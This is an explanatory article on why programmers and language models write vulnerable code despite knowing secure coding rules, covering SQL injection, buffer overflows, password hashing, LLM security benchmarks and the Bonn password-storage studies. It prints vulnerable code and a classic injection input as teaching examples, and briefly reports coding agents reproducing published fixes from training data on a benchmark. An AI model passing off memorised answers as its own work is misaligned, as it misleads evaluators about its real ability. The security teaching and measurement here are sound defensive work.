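# Programmers and Language Models That Know Secure Coding Rules but Write Vulnerable Code

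## What it means to know a secure coding rule and break it

A secure coding rule is an instruction for writing code so that attackers cannot use it against the people who run it. Most are short, such as "keep user input out of the text of a database command", "make sure text fits before copying it into memory", and "never store a password in plain text". OWASP, a foundation for web security, publishes one well-known collection, and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes another, the CERT standards for C and C++. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a separate list that gives a number to each vulnerability class, meaning a recurring type of flaw. SQL injection is CWE-89, and the classic buffer overflow is CWE-120. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of secure code generation by AI, that one rule about checking input covers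 many classes, while a single class may need several rules.

A defence is the code that keeps a given flaw out. Defences against the most common classes of flaw are old and public, and often no longer than the code they replace. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered one against SQL injection since 2004, yet in 2024 the US agencies CISA and the FBI still had to issue an alert about the flaw in commercial products, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*. Ignorance doesn't always explain the flaw, because some of the programmers who leave the defence out could explain why it belongs there. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) reports that large language models (LLMs) do something similar, writing a flaw that they will often name and explain when asked a minute later. An example in code makes it easier to judge whether such a person or model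 "knows" the rule.

### Two flaws and their defences

A program that needs something from a database sends it a query, a command usually written in the language SQL. Suppose a bank's website looks up the balance for whatever name a visitor types. Here are two ways to write it in Python:

```python
# vulnerable: the name becomes part of the command
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"
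db.execute(query)

# defended: the name travels separately
db.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?", (name,))
```

The vulnerable version glues the name into the middle of the command. If the visitor types `tom`, the database looks for an owner called tom and all is well. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* supplies a less friendly input, `tom' or '1'='1`. Now the quotation mark after tom closes the string early, the remainder turns into part of the command, and the database receives this:

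```sql
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every row in the table, and the visitor gets everybody's balance.

The secure version uses a parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement. The program sends the command with a question mark where the value belongs and sends the value separately. The command is already fixed when the value is added, so the database treats a quotation mark in the value as an ordinary character. It searches for a customer whose name is the entire string `tom' or '1'='1` and finds no match.

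The second flaw belongs to C, a language in which the programmer manages memory by hand. This fragment, adapted from SEI's *STR31-C. Guarantee that storage for strings has sufficient space for character data*, builds a file name:

```c
char path[128];

/* vulnerable: no limit on length */
sprintf(path, "%s.txt", name);

/* defended: stops at the size of path */
snprintf(path, sizeof(path), "%s.txt", name);
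```

The first line sets aside a buffer of 128 bytes. `sprintf` writes the name into it, followed by `.txt` and a zero byte that marks the end of the text, without checking whether they fit. The ending takes four bytes and the zero byte takes one, which leaves room for a name of 123 characters. If the name is longer, `sprintf` writes past the end of the buffer into adjacent memory. This is a buffer overflow, and it can do worse than crash the program. The adjacent memory may hold the address at which the program will resume once the current function ends. An attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can replace that address and run their own code with all the program's permissions. SEI lists a real case from 2009, in which calls to `sprintf` exposed NTPd, a program that keeps computers' clocks correct, to this kind of attack.

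`snprintf` takes the size of the buffer as an extra argument and writes no more than the buffer can hold. This prevents the overflow, but the code may still misbehave because the function silently cuts off whatever does not fit. SEI's *STR03-C. Do not inadvertently truncate a string* warns that such cuts lose data and sometimes create a vulnerability. In the fragment above, a name of 127 characters or more would lose the `.txt` ending entirely. A careful programmer therefore also checks the number that `snprintf` returns, which is the length the complete text would have had. Many people who know to use `snprintf` may not know to make this check.

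A programmer can also remember to hash passwords and still store them insecurely, by using a fast hash such as SHA-256. A website must be able to check a password at login without keeping the password itself, because someone may steal the database. It therefore keeps a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and at each login it hashes what the visitor typed and compares the two. A thief who has the hashes can still hash likely passwords and look for a match. A salt, which is a random value drawn for each user and stored beside the hash, gives two people with the same password different hashes, so the thief has to attack each account separately and cannot prepare a table of answers in advance. A deliberately slow hash makes each guess take longer. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity,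 estimates that attackers working offline can compute many billions of hashes per second. The binding part of the guidelines, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, requires a salt of at least 32 bits and recommends making the hash as slow as the server can handle, then slower still as computers get faster. SHA-256 is sound for other purposes, but it was designed to be fast, which makes it wrong for passwords. A draft on password storage from the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, marks it as unsuitable.

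### Four things that pass for knowing

"She knows about SQL injection" might mean that she can name the flaw when shown a vulnerable query, or that she can explain how a quotation mark in the input ends the string early and why a question-mark placeholder prevents this. It might also mean that she can spot the flaw in unfamiliar code without a hint that there is anything to find, or that she writes the parameterised query herself on an ordinary task when nobody has mentioned security. Teachers mostly test naming and explaining, but only the code that ends up in the program matters to an attacker.

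Suppose a developer learned about SQL injection in a course. On the exam, she sees a vulnerable query next to the input `tom' or '1'='1` and has to say what is wrong. She names the vulnerability, explains how it works and gets full marks.

A month later a colleague asks her to review a change to the company's software. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) wrote a change of this kind for an experiment in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* It had 137 lines of Java, spread over two classes and six methods, for managing employees' vacations. One method joins an employee number into the text of a query. The study's opening page described it as research on code review and didn't mention security. Code like this doesn't show a hostile input beside the query. The dangerous value has the harmless name `employeeID`, and a reviewer who is checking that the vacation days add up may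 miss the problem despite understanding every word on the line. In the review, unlike in the exam, she hasn't been told that something is wrong or where to look.

Then she writes a search page of her own. She builds the query by joining strings, tries the page with a few customers' names, and it works, because for ordinary names the joined string and the parameterised query return the same rows. A customer called O'Brien would produce an error, which might or might not make her reconsider the code. The missing defence does not show in normal use, so running the code, the usual way to find mistakes, gives her almost no help.

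She could also fail while trying to do the right thing. Java's class for parameterised queries is called `PreparedStatement`, and SANS, a security training organisation, warns that a programmer can build the text of a `PreparedStatement` by joining strings, which leaves the query as vulnerable as before. Someone who knows only the rule "use prepared statements" can follow it and still write the flaw. The question mark in a prepared statement can stand for a value but not for a column name or sort direction. If visitors may choose how to order the results, that part of the query cannot be parameterised, and OWASP recommends redesigning the query or accepting only names from a fixed list. A developer who has learned the rule without its limits is likely to go back to joining strings here.

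Different mistakes can leave the same flaw in a finished program, such as a string-built query that an attacker can exploit. A developer who never thought about injection has a different problem from one who thought about it and got the defence wrong. Patir and colleagues build their account of language models around this difference. They divide knowledge of a rule into what it states, why breaking it creates a vulnerability, how to apply it and when it is relevant. They test all four with fixed-answer questions, and separately measure whether the code a model writes both works and withstands an attack. Even a correct answer about when a rule applies counts only as knowing the rule, not as having applied it. They make this division because a failed security test doesn't distinguish between failures that call for different remedies, such as not knowing the rule, not recognising that it is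 relevant, or putting a check in the wrong place.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this distinction to concepts in general. It measures how often a model fails to use a concept that it has defined correctly, when the task is to classify, generate or edit examples. Human examiners usually take a good definition as a sign that someone can also use the concept, but the developer above shows that this inference can fail even for people.

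### How a language model writes code

An LLM is a neural network that takes in a text and, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, puts out a probability for every possible next word. Strictly the units are tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the slightly longer text. In symbols, each step computes

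P(wᵢ | prompt, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where the prompt is the text the user supplied and the w's are the tokens produced so far. Raschka, who writes tutorials on the subject, stresses that the order is strict: the next token cannot be chosen until the current one exists. The loop ends when the model produces a special end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. A great deal fits into this scheme. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) present almost any language task as a matter of predicting words, and that includes both explaining a vulnerability and writing one.

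The model follows the same procedure in both cases, but it has different text to continue. When a user pastes in the bank query and asks whether it has a vulnerability, the prompt already contains the full joined string and the word "vulnerability". In the model's training text, such questions are mostly followed by talk about security, and the answer may need only a yes and the name of a famous flaw. When the user asks instead for a function that returns the balance for a given name, there is no flaw to look at yet, and nothing in the prompt concerns attackers. The likely continuation is whatever code usually goes with such requests, and much of that code is bad. *DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that code models can reproduce insecure patterns in their training data.

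In the bank example, a single token can determine whether the code is safe. After the model has produced `WHERE owner =`, the next token will be, roughly, either a question mark, which leads to the parameterised query, or a quotation mark, which makes the joined string the natural continuation because every later token depends on the ones before it. To write the query safely, the model must give `?` a high probability in a text about bank balances, whereas to answer the question about the code, it must give "SQL injection" a high probability in a text about vulnerabilities. A model that does one well won't necessarily do the other well, although one would hope for some connection.

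A language model can look ahead as it writes. Anthropic traced the internal workings of one of its Claude models as it wrote verse and found candidate rhymes active before the model began the line that would end in one of them. Current models can also draft code in written reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to fix a bad line. *SecReason* (2026) describes a system that monitors this reasoning for vulnerable drafts and guides the model to repair them. But a draft only improves if something leads the model to check it for security, and a request for code that retrieves a bank balance may not do that.

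### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for why a programmer or a model breaks a rule it can state. The first is that they know the rule, but nothing in the task prompts them to use it. The second is that their knowledge is incomplete, so they can name and explain the flaw but can't recognise where the rule applies or write the defence correctly. The third is that working conditions, such as deadlines, the design of the library or the required form of the answer, determine what they write regardless of what they know.

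Each answer implies a different remedy. If the knowledge is merely unused, it should be enough to make a security request, an explicit instruction that the code must be secure, with no details about how. If the knowledge is incomplete, the same request will produce failed attempts at security, such as hashing passwords with SHA-256 or building a `PreparedStatement` from joined strings. The programmer or model then needs teaching, which for a model means further training or a prompt that spells out the defence. If the rule is broken because of the conditions, the remedy is to change them. A company can allow more time, or choose a library with a secure default, one that is safe unless the programmer switches the safety off. A model's user can relax a format constraint, a demand on the form of the output (such as code only or a fixed template) that has nothing to do with security.

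In practice people mix these freely. CISA and the FBI blame SQL injection on developers' inattention, which sounds like idle knowledge, and then recommend libraries that make the secure route the default, which is a change of conditions. This is reasonable policy, because a good default protects code whether the programmer was forgetful, half-taught or hurried. For the same reason, we learn very little from its success about which kind of programmer wrote the code. A bare security request is more informative, because it contains no instructions for building the defence. If a programmer who left the defence out now writes it correctly, they probably had the knowledge all along, unless they looked it up. This test is imperfect, though, because the programmer also learns from the request that security is part of the job and worth spending time on, which changes the working conditions too.

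## How often language models write flaws they can explain

To measure the problem, a researcher has a model review code for vulnerabilities and, as a separate task, write code on request with no mention of attackers. The explanation-generation gap is the difference between the two scores:

gap = share of flaws identified in review − share of programs written without the flaw

A model that identifies 80 of 100 flaws and writes 60 of 100 programs securely has a gap of 20 percentage points.

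In April 2026 Sandoval and his co-authors named this difference the Format-Reliability Gap. They argue that more training on secure code is the wrong fix, because the model has already learned what a vulnerability is but demands on the format of its output keep it from applying that knowledge. If they are right, removing those demands should make the same model's code safer without changing its review score. Sandoval's own article about the work gives no rate for either task. Other researchers have published both scores for the same models, but their figures need some care to interpret.

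### Twenty models on both tasks

Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, tested 20 models on their CoV-Eval benchmark. In the writing task, the models completed 324 unfinished programs, each of which made it easy to introduce one of 18 types of vulnerability. Of these programs, 54 came from an earlier study of GitHub Copilot, and GPT-4o wrote the other 270 as harder variations. A separate model, trained to judge code as human experts would, then checked each completion for the expected flaw.

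The review task used 531 finished programs from the same Copilot study, 477 of them vulnerable. Each model had to say whether a program was vulnerable, pick the class of flaw from a list and point to the line at fault. The models, all old by now, ranged from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet down to small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

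Mou and colleagues conclude that most models are good at identifying vulnerable code but still tend to write it. The models wrote secure code between 56% and 79% of the time. Most were better at flagging vulnerable programs in review than at writing secure ones, and two flagged every vulnerable program. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 95.8% of vulnerable programs but wrote 75.9% of its own programs securely, a gap of about 20 points. GPT-4o's gap was about 27 points.

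### What false alarms do to the score

Nine in ten of the programs in that review task were vulnerable. A "model" that answered yes to everything, without reading a line, would therefore catch every flaw. It would do just as well on the F1 score, a common measure that is supposed to penalise false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

None of the 20 models scored a higher F1 than answering yes every time, which gives 477 hits, 54 false alarms and no misses, for an F1 of 954/1008, or 94.64%.

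The published scores are enough to work out how many clean programs each model flagged. Llama 3.1 8B caught 457 flaws and missed 20, and its F1 was 92.89%. The formula then gives 50 false alarms, out of a possible 54. The same calculation for other models in the study gives this:

| Model | Vulnerable programs flagged | Clean programs flagged | Own programs written securely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 52 of 54 (96%) | 72.8% |
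| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.3% | 48 of 54 (89%) | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 50 of 54 (93%) | 75.9% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 100% | 54 of 54 (100%) | 69.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 14 of 54 (26%) | 71.9% |

Llama usually answered yes whether or not the flaw was present, so the 20-point gap between its answers and its writing is not evidence that it could identify what was wrong. Mistral 7B distinguished vulnerable programs from clean ones best of all 20 models, but by only 14 points, and it missed most of the flaws.

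The models may be better than these results suggest, because some of the 54 clean programs may have flaws that nobody labelled, and the prompt encourages a yes by casting the model as an experienced vulnerability analyst and warning that the code may be vulnerable. But the models also did badly when they had to name the class of flaw. GPT-4o chose the right label for 43% of the programs, Llama 3.1 8B for 34%, and Qwen1.5 14B, which caught every flaw, for 12%.

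In a better test from the same study, Mou and colleagues had each model review the 324 programs it had completed itself. Most were secure, so a model could no longer score well by flagging every program. The study labels one column of results "recall", which should mean the share of flawed programs caught, but in all 20 rows the percentage corresponds to a whole number of *secure* programs. It must be the share of secure programs that the model correctly passed. On that reading, this column and the accuracy column together show that GPT-4 Turbo flagged 66 of its 81 flawed programs (81%) and 65 of its 243 secure ones (27%).

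GPT-4 Turbo could distinguish flawed programs it had just written from secure ones. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 76% of its flawed programs but also 58% of its secure ones. The difference between the two rates was 32 to 55 percentage points for the four proprietary models and no more than about 23 for any of the 16 open ones. These figures depend on the accuracy of the judge model that classified programs as flawed or secure, which agreed with human experts on roughly three programs in four.

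More recent work has the same weakness as CoV-Eval's main review task. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, took 89 programs in which their own tool had proved a flaw, by finding an input that triggers it, and gave each one back to the model that had written it. The five models flagged 70 of them, or 78.7%. Blain and Noiseux, who founded a company that makes the tool, set this figure against a rate of 55.8% vulnerable code. That rate comes from a larger set of prompts and a partly different set of models, however. On the 50 prompts and five models behind the review experiment, 64.8% of the programs were vulnerable and 35.2% were not, so the subtraction should read:

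78.7 − 35.2 = 43.5 points

This is a big gap, but Blain and Noiseux gave the models no clean code to review. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own flawed programs, but it might have flagged clean ones too.

A model reviewing code can list as many flaws as it is allowed, including some that aren't vulnerabilities. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked the coding agent Claude Code to review nine scripts by other models and list at most five vulnerabilities in each. It listed five for every script, 45 in total. After duplicates were merged, the list included dead code, which never runs.

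False alarms can distort the writing score too, if a model checks the code. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven AI tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini, 81 requests for Python code that tend to produce one of 12 classes of vulnerability. They used CodeQL, a static analyser, to detect six of the classes. CodeQL found no instances of the other six, so they had GPT-4o look for those. GPT-4o therefore checked its own code as well as the other tools' code. The same model flagged 52 of 54 clean programs in CoV-Eval, although Morkonda and colleagues instructed it to report a flaw only with high confidence.

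All seven tools wrote vulnerable code. Most of the flaws were of critical or high severity, which is unsurprising because 11 of the 12 classes carry one of those ratings. The study adds to the evidence that language models write vulnerable code, but the tools were not given a review task, so it does not measure how often they write flaws they can identify.

Newer benchmarks for reviewing do count false alarms. The web hosting company Vercel released *DeepsecBench* in July 2026. It has models search application code for vulnerabilities, then combines the share of flaws they find and the share of their reports that are correct into one score. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with only 35.58. Searching an application is much harder than answering a question about ten lines of code, so GPT-5.6 Sol may still recognise almost any textbook flaw it is shown.

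### Why the gap depends on the prompt

Llama 3.1 8B completed the 54 original CoV-Eval programs securely 53.7% of the time, and the 270 variations written by GPT-4o 80.4% of the time. The gap between its review score and its rate of secure completions is therefore 42 points on the originals and 15 on the variations, although only the code it had to continue was different. Mou and colleagues noticed that 40% of GPT-4o's first drafts already contained defences such as input checks, and had people screen them out. Subtler hints may have survived, and models tend to continue careful code with more careful code.

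An import line in the prompt can affect whether a model writes vulnerable code. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write functions that read YAML, a text format for settings and data. Some ways of loading a YAML file let an attacker who wrote the file run code. In Python, where the prompt imported the unsafe loader, 80% of the working programs were vulnerable. In JavaScript, whose loader is safe by default, none were. It is unlikely that the models knew about the danger only when writing JavaScript.

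A more precise prompt can make the resulting code more or less secure. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) compares prompts that specify the task in more or less detail. Vaguer prompts led to more vulnerabilities in access control, the code that decides who may do what. Injection flaws did not follow this pattern. Their rate was 27% at one of the vaguer levels and higher at the two clearest. The proposed explanation is that a precise description leads the model to the most direct implementation, which for a database query means joining strings. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) report in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* that much smaller changes to a prompt can also lead to vulnerable code.

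Some prompts tell the model which defence to use. Among the requests that Morkonda and colleagues used, those about storing credentials all mention that the password is hashed, and some name bcrypt, a deliberately slow hash. Following such a request shows that a model can take instructions, but reveals little about what it would do unprompted. A prompt can also encourage a flaw by supplying half a line of string joining for the model to finish. Researchers' choice of prompts can therefore make the gap between what the same model can explain and what it writes large or small, so a writing score means little without the prompts used to test it.

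CoV-Eval's writing prompt also restricts the output format, demanding code and no explanation, and Blain and Noiseux told their models to leave out commentary. Sandoval's explanation could therefore apply to both studies, but neither tested it by repeating the same tasks without the restriction. CoV-Eval's review results fit this explanation badly, because the models reported vulnerabilities freely even though the review prompt was at least as strict, requiring them to fill in a fixed template with three fields. However, a template with a field for vulnerabilities also prompts the model to look for them.

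### Working code from current models

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure. In CoV-Eval the highest rate of secure code, 79%, belongs to Qwen1.5 7B, which solved only 28% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of programming ability. GPT-4o solved 90% of those problems and had a lower rate of secure code. Newer benchmarks close this loophole by running two sets of tests on the same program, one to see whether it does its job and one to attack it. They yield another difference, which researchers call the functionality-security gap:

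functionality-security gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

The number measures how often a developer who accepts code because it works ends up with a vulnerability. It involves no review task, so it does not measure whether the model could have explained the flaw.

The YAML functions come from the largest recent study of this kind, which Santos de Moura and colleagues published in October 2026. They had each of 32 models attempt every task in CWEval 100 times. CWEval has 119 tasks in five programming languages and covers 31 vulnerability classes. The prompts did not ask for secure code. Among the newest flagship models, the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that both worked and were secure ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of Gemini's programs, 94% worked and about 66% both worked and were secure,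 so roughly three in ten of the working programs were vulnerable.

These tasks each require a single function, but *BaxBench* requires the complete server side of a web application, which it then tests with attacks. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of the applications to work, and on average about half of each model's working applications could be exploited. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports new runs from October 2026, each with 28 applications. In one run without a security reminder, 26 applications worked and 17 of those withstood the attacks. In two further runs, in which a coding agent wrote the code, 16 of 23 and 18 of 24 working applications withstood them. A quarter to a third of the working applications were still exploitable, a clear improvement on the 2025 average.

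The results are far worse when the code has to fit into an existing project. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from real software repositories. Claude 4 Sonnet, working as an agent, solved 11.8% of them both correctly and securely. Across the agents tested, 79.3% of working solutions were insecure.

The security company Endor Labs runs newer agents on the same tasks. In April 2026 the top entry in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor, with 84.9% of its solutions working and 24.0% secure. The same model in OpenAI's own agent, Codex, reached 62.6% and 22.4%. Cursor's share of working solutions was 22 points higher than Codex's, but its share of secure ones was less than two points higher. Even 24% may overstate the models' ability to write secure code, since a later audit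 by Endor Labs found that some agents had reproduced the published fix from their training data.

SusVibes builds its tasks around vulnerabilities from real projects. Because these are places where human programmers have already made mistakes, its rates don't measure the share of flawed code in everyday work. They do show that a model can score well on isolated functions and still miss a defence that depends on the surrounding code.

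### Capability and the size of the gap

Newer models write safer code. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the newest flagship in each of seven model families produced more code that was both working and secure than the family's first. The functionality-security gap doesn't always narrow, though, because the share of working code also rises. Google's flagships went from 69% working code to 94%, and their security improved by about as much, so the gap was almost unchanged. OpenAI's gap fell from 30 points with GPT-4o to about 10 with GPT-5, and was 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues had found a similar fall for GPT models on the same tasks and no significant change for Meta's Llama family.

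The rates of some flaws have barely changed. In log injection, a program writes a visitor's text into its log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. Nearly every model in the October study still makes this mistake almost every time, although preventing it takes a single step.

This may help explain why the security company Veracode sees so little progress, since log injection is one of only four vulnerability classes in its test. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports an average of 55% secure code, and a summer edition, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, reports 56%. GPT-5.5 scored well above average, at 68%.

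The models can often produce the defence, but not reliably. The gap shrank in every family when Santos de Moura and colleagues allowed 50 attempts at each task and looked for at least one that was both working and secure, but people who use a coding assistant usually take the first answer.

The most direct sign that current models know how to avoid the flaws they write comes from a study by Ilya Kabanov, funded by the security company Checkmarx. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, describes the results for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks. Between 83% and 95% of their answers worked, but only 24% to 36% were also free of the flaw in question. In several cases that Kabanov checked, a model had named the exact defence in its planning notes and then written the code without it. Nobody had asked the model whether the code was vulnerable,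 so a false alarm cannot explain this. Several cases do not show how often this happens, though, and nobody seems to have published a rate for the newest models with clean code as a control.

Results from small open models, which researchers can run and take apart on their own machines, may be a poor substitute for the missing results. In CoV-Eval, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4 Turbo wrote secure code equally often, about 75% of the time, but GPT-4 Turbo was three times as good at telling its flawed programs from its sound ones. The small model therefore had less knowledge that it could fail to use. As models improve, they could for a while learn to recognise flaws faster than they learn to avoid them, which would widen the gap between what they know and what they write. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) suggests the opposite, concluding that strong models are better than weak ones at acting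 on the vulnerabilities they recognise.

Size doesn't reliably predict the functionality-security gap within a model family either. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 comparisons between flagships and their cheaper, compact versions and found no significant difference in 13. In eight of the other nine, the compact model had the wider gap. In the ninth, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM 4.7 Flash had nearly the same gap as its flagship, but only because it was worse by similar amounts at writing working code and at writing secure code. Sandoval lists as an open question whether his account of the cause holds for models of other sizes and designs.

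## First view: programmers have the knowledge but nothing calls on it

If programmers know a rule but have no reason to think of it while they work, asking for secure code should be enough to make them follow it. The strongest evidence for this view comes from the University of Bonn, where researchers had programmers write code that stores passwords and asked only some of them to do it securely. Password storage suits this test because the need for security ought to be obvious from the task, and researchers can see from the finished code whether the programmer tried to protect the passwords.

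### Twenty students and a registration page

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, paid 20 computer science students 100 euros each to spend a working day in the lab. The students had to imagine they were on a team building a social network for their university, and write the code that registers a new user. The web pages and the database already existed, and the students could look up anything they liked online. The researchers asked ten of them to store the passwords securely. They told the other ten that the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use, and left security out of their task description.

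A framework is a ready-made foundation for an application. Half of each group used the Spring framework, which includes a password encoder that salts and hashes passwords. The encoder is opt-in, so it doesn't help programmers who don't look for it. The other half used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which has no such component, so they had to write the salting and hashing code themselves or find a library for it.

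The researchers scored each program's password storage from 0 to 7. A program earned one point each for hashing the password, salting it, producing a long enough hash, repeating the hash often enough to slow an attacker down, generating the salt at random and making it at least 32 bits long. The seventh point was for using a hash that also needs a lot of memory, which makes guessing passwords even harder. No program earned the seventh point, and the researchers counted six points as secure.

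None of the ten students who weren't asked for security protected the passwords. Of the ten who were asked, seven hashed the passwords and four reached six points.

Differences in knowledge do not explain this result. After the task, the students answered four survey questions about their security expertise, for a total score between 4 and 28. One student who did not get the request scored 23, tied for the highest, and could explain hashing and salting in an interview. He stored the passwords in plain text and finished in under two and a half hours, with most of the day left. A student who got the request scored 8, the lowest of all 20, and could not explain either idea. He found Spring's encoder and stored the passwords with the slow hash bcrypt, which earned him six points, but the rest of his program still didn't work after seven hours.

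Two students are weak evidence, but the averages follow the same pattern. The ten students without the request rated their own knowledge of secure password storage at 4.2 out of 7 on average, while the four who reached six points rated theirs at 3.0. Six of those ten could explain in the interview what a salt is for, but none of them used one.

These are self-ratings, and students who know a lot may also be more aware of what they don't know. The interviews are better evidence, but they came after the survey. The Bonn group later reviewed screen recordings of 38 students and found that 14 had looked up password storage while filling in the survey, and one had copied an answer about hash functions from Wikipedia. Students may have picked up some of the understanding they showed in the interviews while filling in the survey.

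The most suggestive observation comes from a pilot with seven students. Some of those who had not been asked for security finished the task, saw questions about secure password storage in the exit survey, and went back to add it to their code. Naiakshina and colleagues conclude that these students had the skill but had not thought it necessary. This is close to an ideal test of the first view, since the same person changed the same program after reading only the survey questions. However, the researchers do not report how many students did this or how good their defences were. They also discarded the pilot's results because the students had expected a shorter session and some gave up in frustration.

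When the interviewer asked the ten students in the main study why they had not secured the passwords, eight said that the task hadn't required it or that they hadn't known it did. One student said the task had seemed to be "just to store information in tables", which suggests that security never came to mind. But the same student also said the study had not seemed to be about security, which suggests that the student did think of it and decided that nobody wanted it.

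### Forty students

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) extended the experiment to 40 students in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, replacing two of the original 20 whose data they could not use. The result held, as none of the 20 students who did not get the request handed in a program that hashed the passwords, while 12 of the 20 who got it did. Nine of those 12 reached six points.

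The lab computers kept every version of the code, so the researchers could also see who had tried and given up. Fourteen students tried with the request, and two tried without it. One of the two had a working version that hashed the passwords, with each user's email address as the salt. He then deleted part of his code by accident, could not repair it, and handed in a program without the defence.

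Six students ignored the request. All of them said technical problems, such as database connection errors, had kept them from working on security. Even people who knew the study was about secure passwords wanted to get the program working first.

Every student who succeeded had copied security code from the web. They needed to realise that a defence existed, search for it and pick a decent example, and the request was enough to make them do that. This fits the view that nothing had called on their knowledge, but because they copied the code, we can't tell from it how much they knew before they started searching.

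The comparison of the two frameworks supports the first view more directly. Among students with the request, seven of the ten who used Spring reached six points, against two of the ten who used JSF. Spring's encoder applied sensible settings for them, whereas JSF users took whatever settings they found online. However, among everyone who had attempted security, the difference in scores between the frameworks was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Among students without the request, Spring made no difference because none of the ten used its encoder. In the 2017 survey, one of them couldn't say whether Spring would have helped, "because I didn't look for it".

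The survey answers support this view less strongly. Of the 20 students who did not get the request, eight did not know that hashing and salting matter for storing passwords. Another two believed their passwords were secure, although they had done nothing to secure them. These ten had little or no knowledge to call on. The other ten fit the first view better. Three said that functionality had mattered more to them, three knew that the task needed security but gave no reason for leaving it out, two said it was not part of the task, and two had tried and failed. Some students may have claimed knowledge they lacked out of embarrassment, and others may have claimed ignorance to avoid explaining themselves, so the even split is only a rough guide.

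### Freelancers who thought the job was real

No real passwords were at stake in the student study, and many of the students said they would have stored passwords securely for a real company. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that ran a site for sharing sports photos and had just lost its developer. They hired programmers through Freelancer.com to write the registration code using JSF, and told them it was a study only after paying them. Forty-three freelancers completed the job. The researchers left one out of the statistics because he had suspected it was a study.

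Half of the job descriptions asked for secure password storage. Of the freelancers who received this request, 13 of 21 hashed the passwords in their first submission. Of those who did not, 4 of 21 did. The size of the effect can be expressed as an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a hashed password in one group by the odds in the other:

odds ratio = (13/8) / (4/17) ≈ 6.9

The study's exact test estimates the ratio slightly differently, at 6.55, with a confidence interval from 1.44 to 37.04. The request very probably helped, but the study had too few people to show whether it helped a little or enormously. The publisher has issued a corrigendum to the paper, which is worth checking before reusing its figures.

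Offering more money had no clear effect on whether the freelancers hashed the passwords. The researchers offered some freelancers €100 and others €200, but eventually paid everyone €200. Six of the 20 who expected the lower fee hashed the passwords at the first attempt, compared with 11 of the 22 who expected the higher one. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance in groups this small. The freelancers had between one and 15 years of practice in Java, but those with more years did not score significantly higher, and neither did those who had stored passwords before. With about ten people in each condition, however, the study could detect only large effects.

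The fee did affect who took the job. At €100, 12 of 18 freelancers accepted the version that did not mention security, but only 11 of 31 accepted the version that did. At €200, the figures were 11 of 14 and 14 of 20. Freelancers seem to regard security as extra work that deserves extra pay. One who had submitted code that stored passwords in plain text asked for another €20 to fix it. The difference in acceptance also complicates the main comparison, because freelancers who could not store passwords securely had a reason to turn down the version that asked for secure storage. Those who accepted it may have been more capable than the group without the request, in which case some of the difference between 13 and 4 is not due to the reminder.

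What programmers say about their habits is poor evidence of what they do. In a survey after the job, 30 freelancers said they store passwords securely even when nobody tells them to, but 14 of them had just submitted a first version that didn't. Among the students who were asked to store passwords securely, 14 believed they had succeeded, and nine of those said they would have done it without being asked. Only two of the 20 students who weren't asked even tried.

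### Open studies and company developers

The request had a similar effect when the freelancers were not deceived. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on the same website but announced it as academic research. Of the 22 freelancers who received the request, 15 stored the passwords securely, compared with 5 of the 21 who did not receive it. The simple odds ratio is again 6.9. The interval is wide, so such a close match between the two ratios is luck, but the replication makes it hard to attribute the effect to one odd sample. It also weakens the objection that people are careless only because they know they are in a study.

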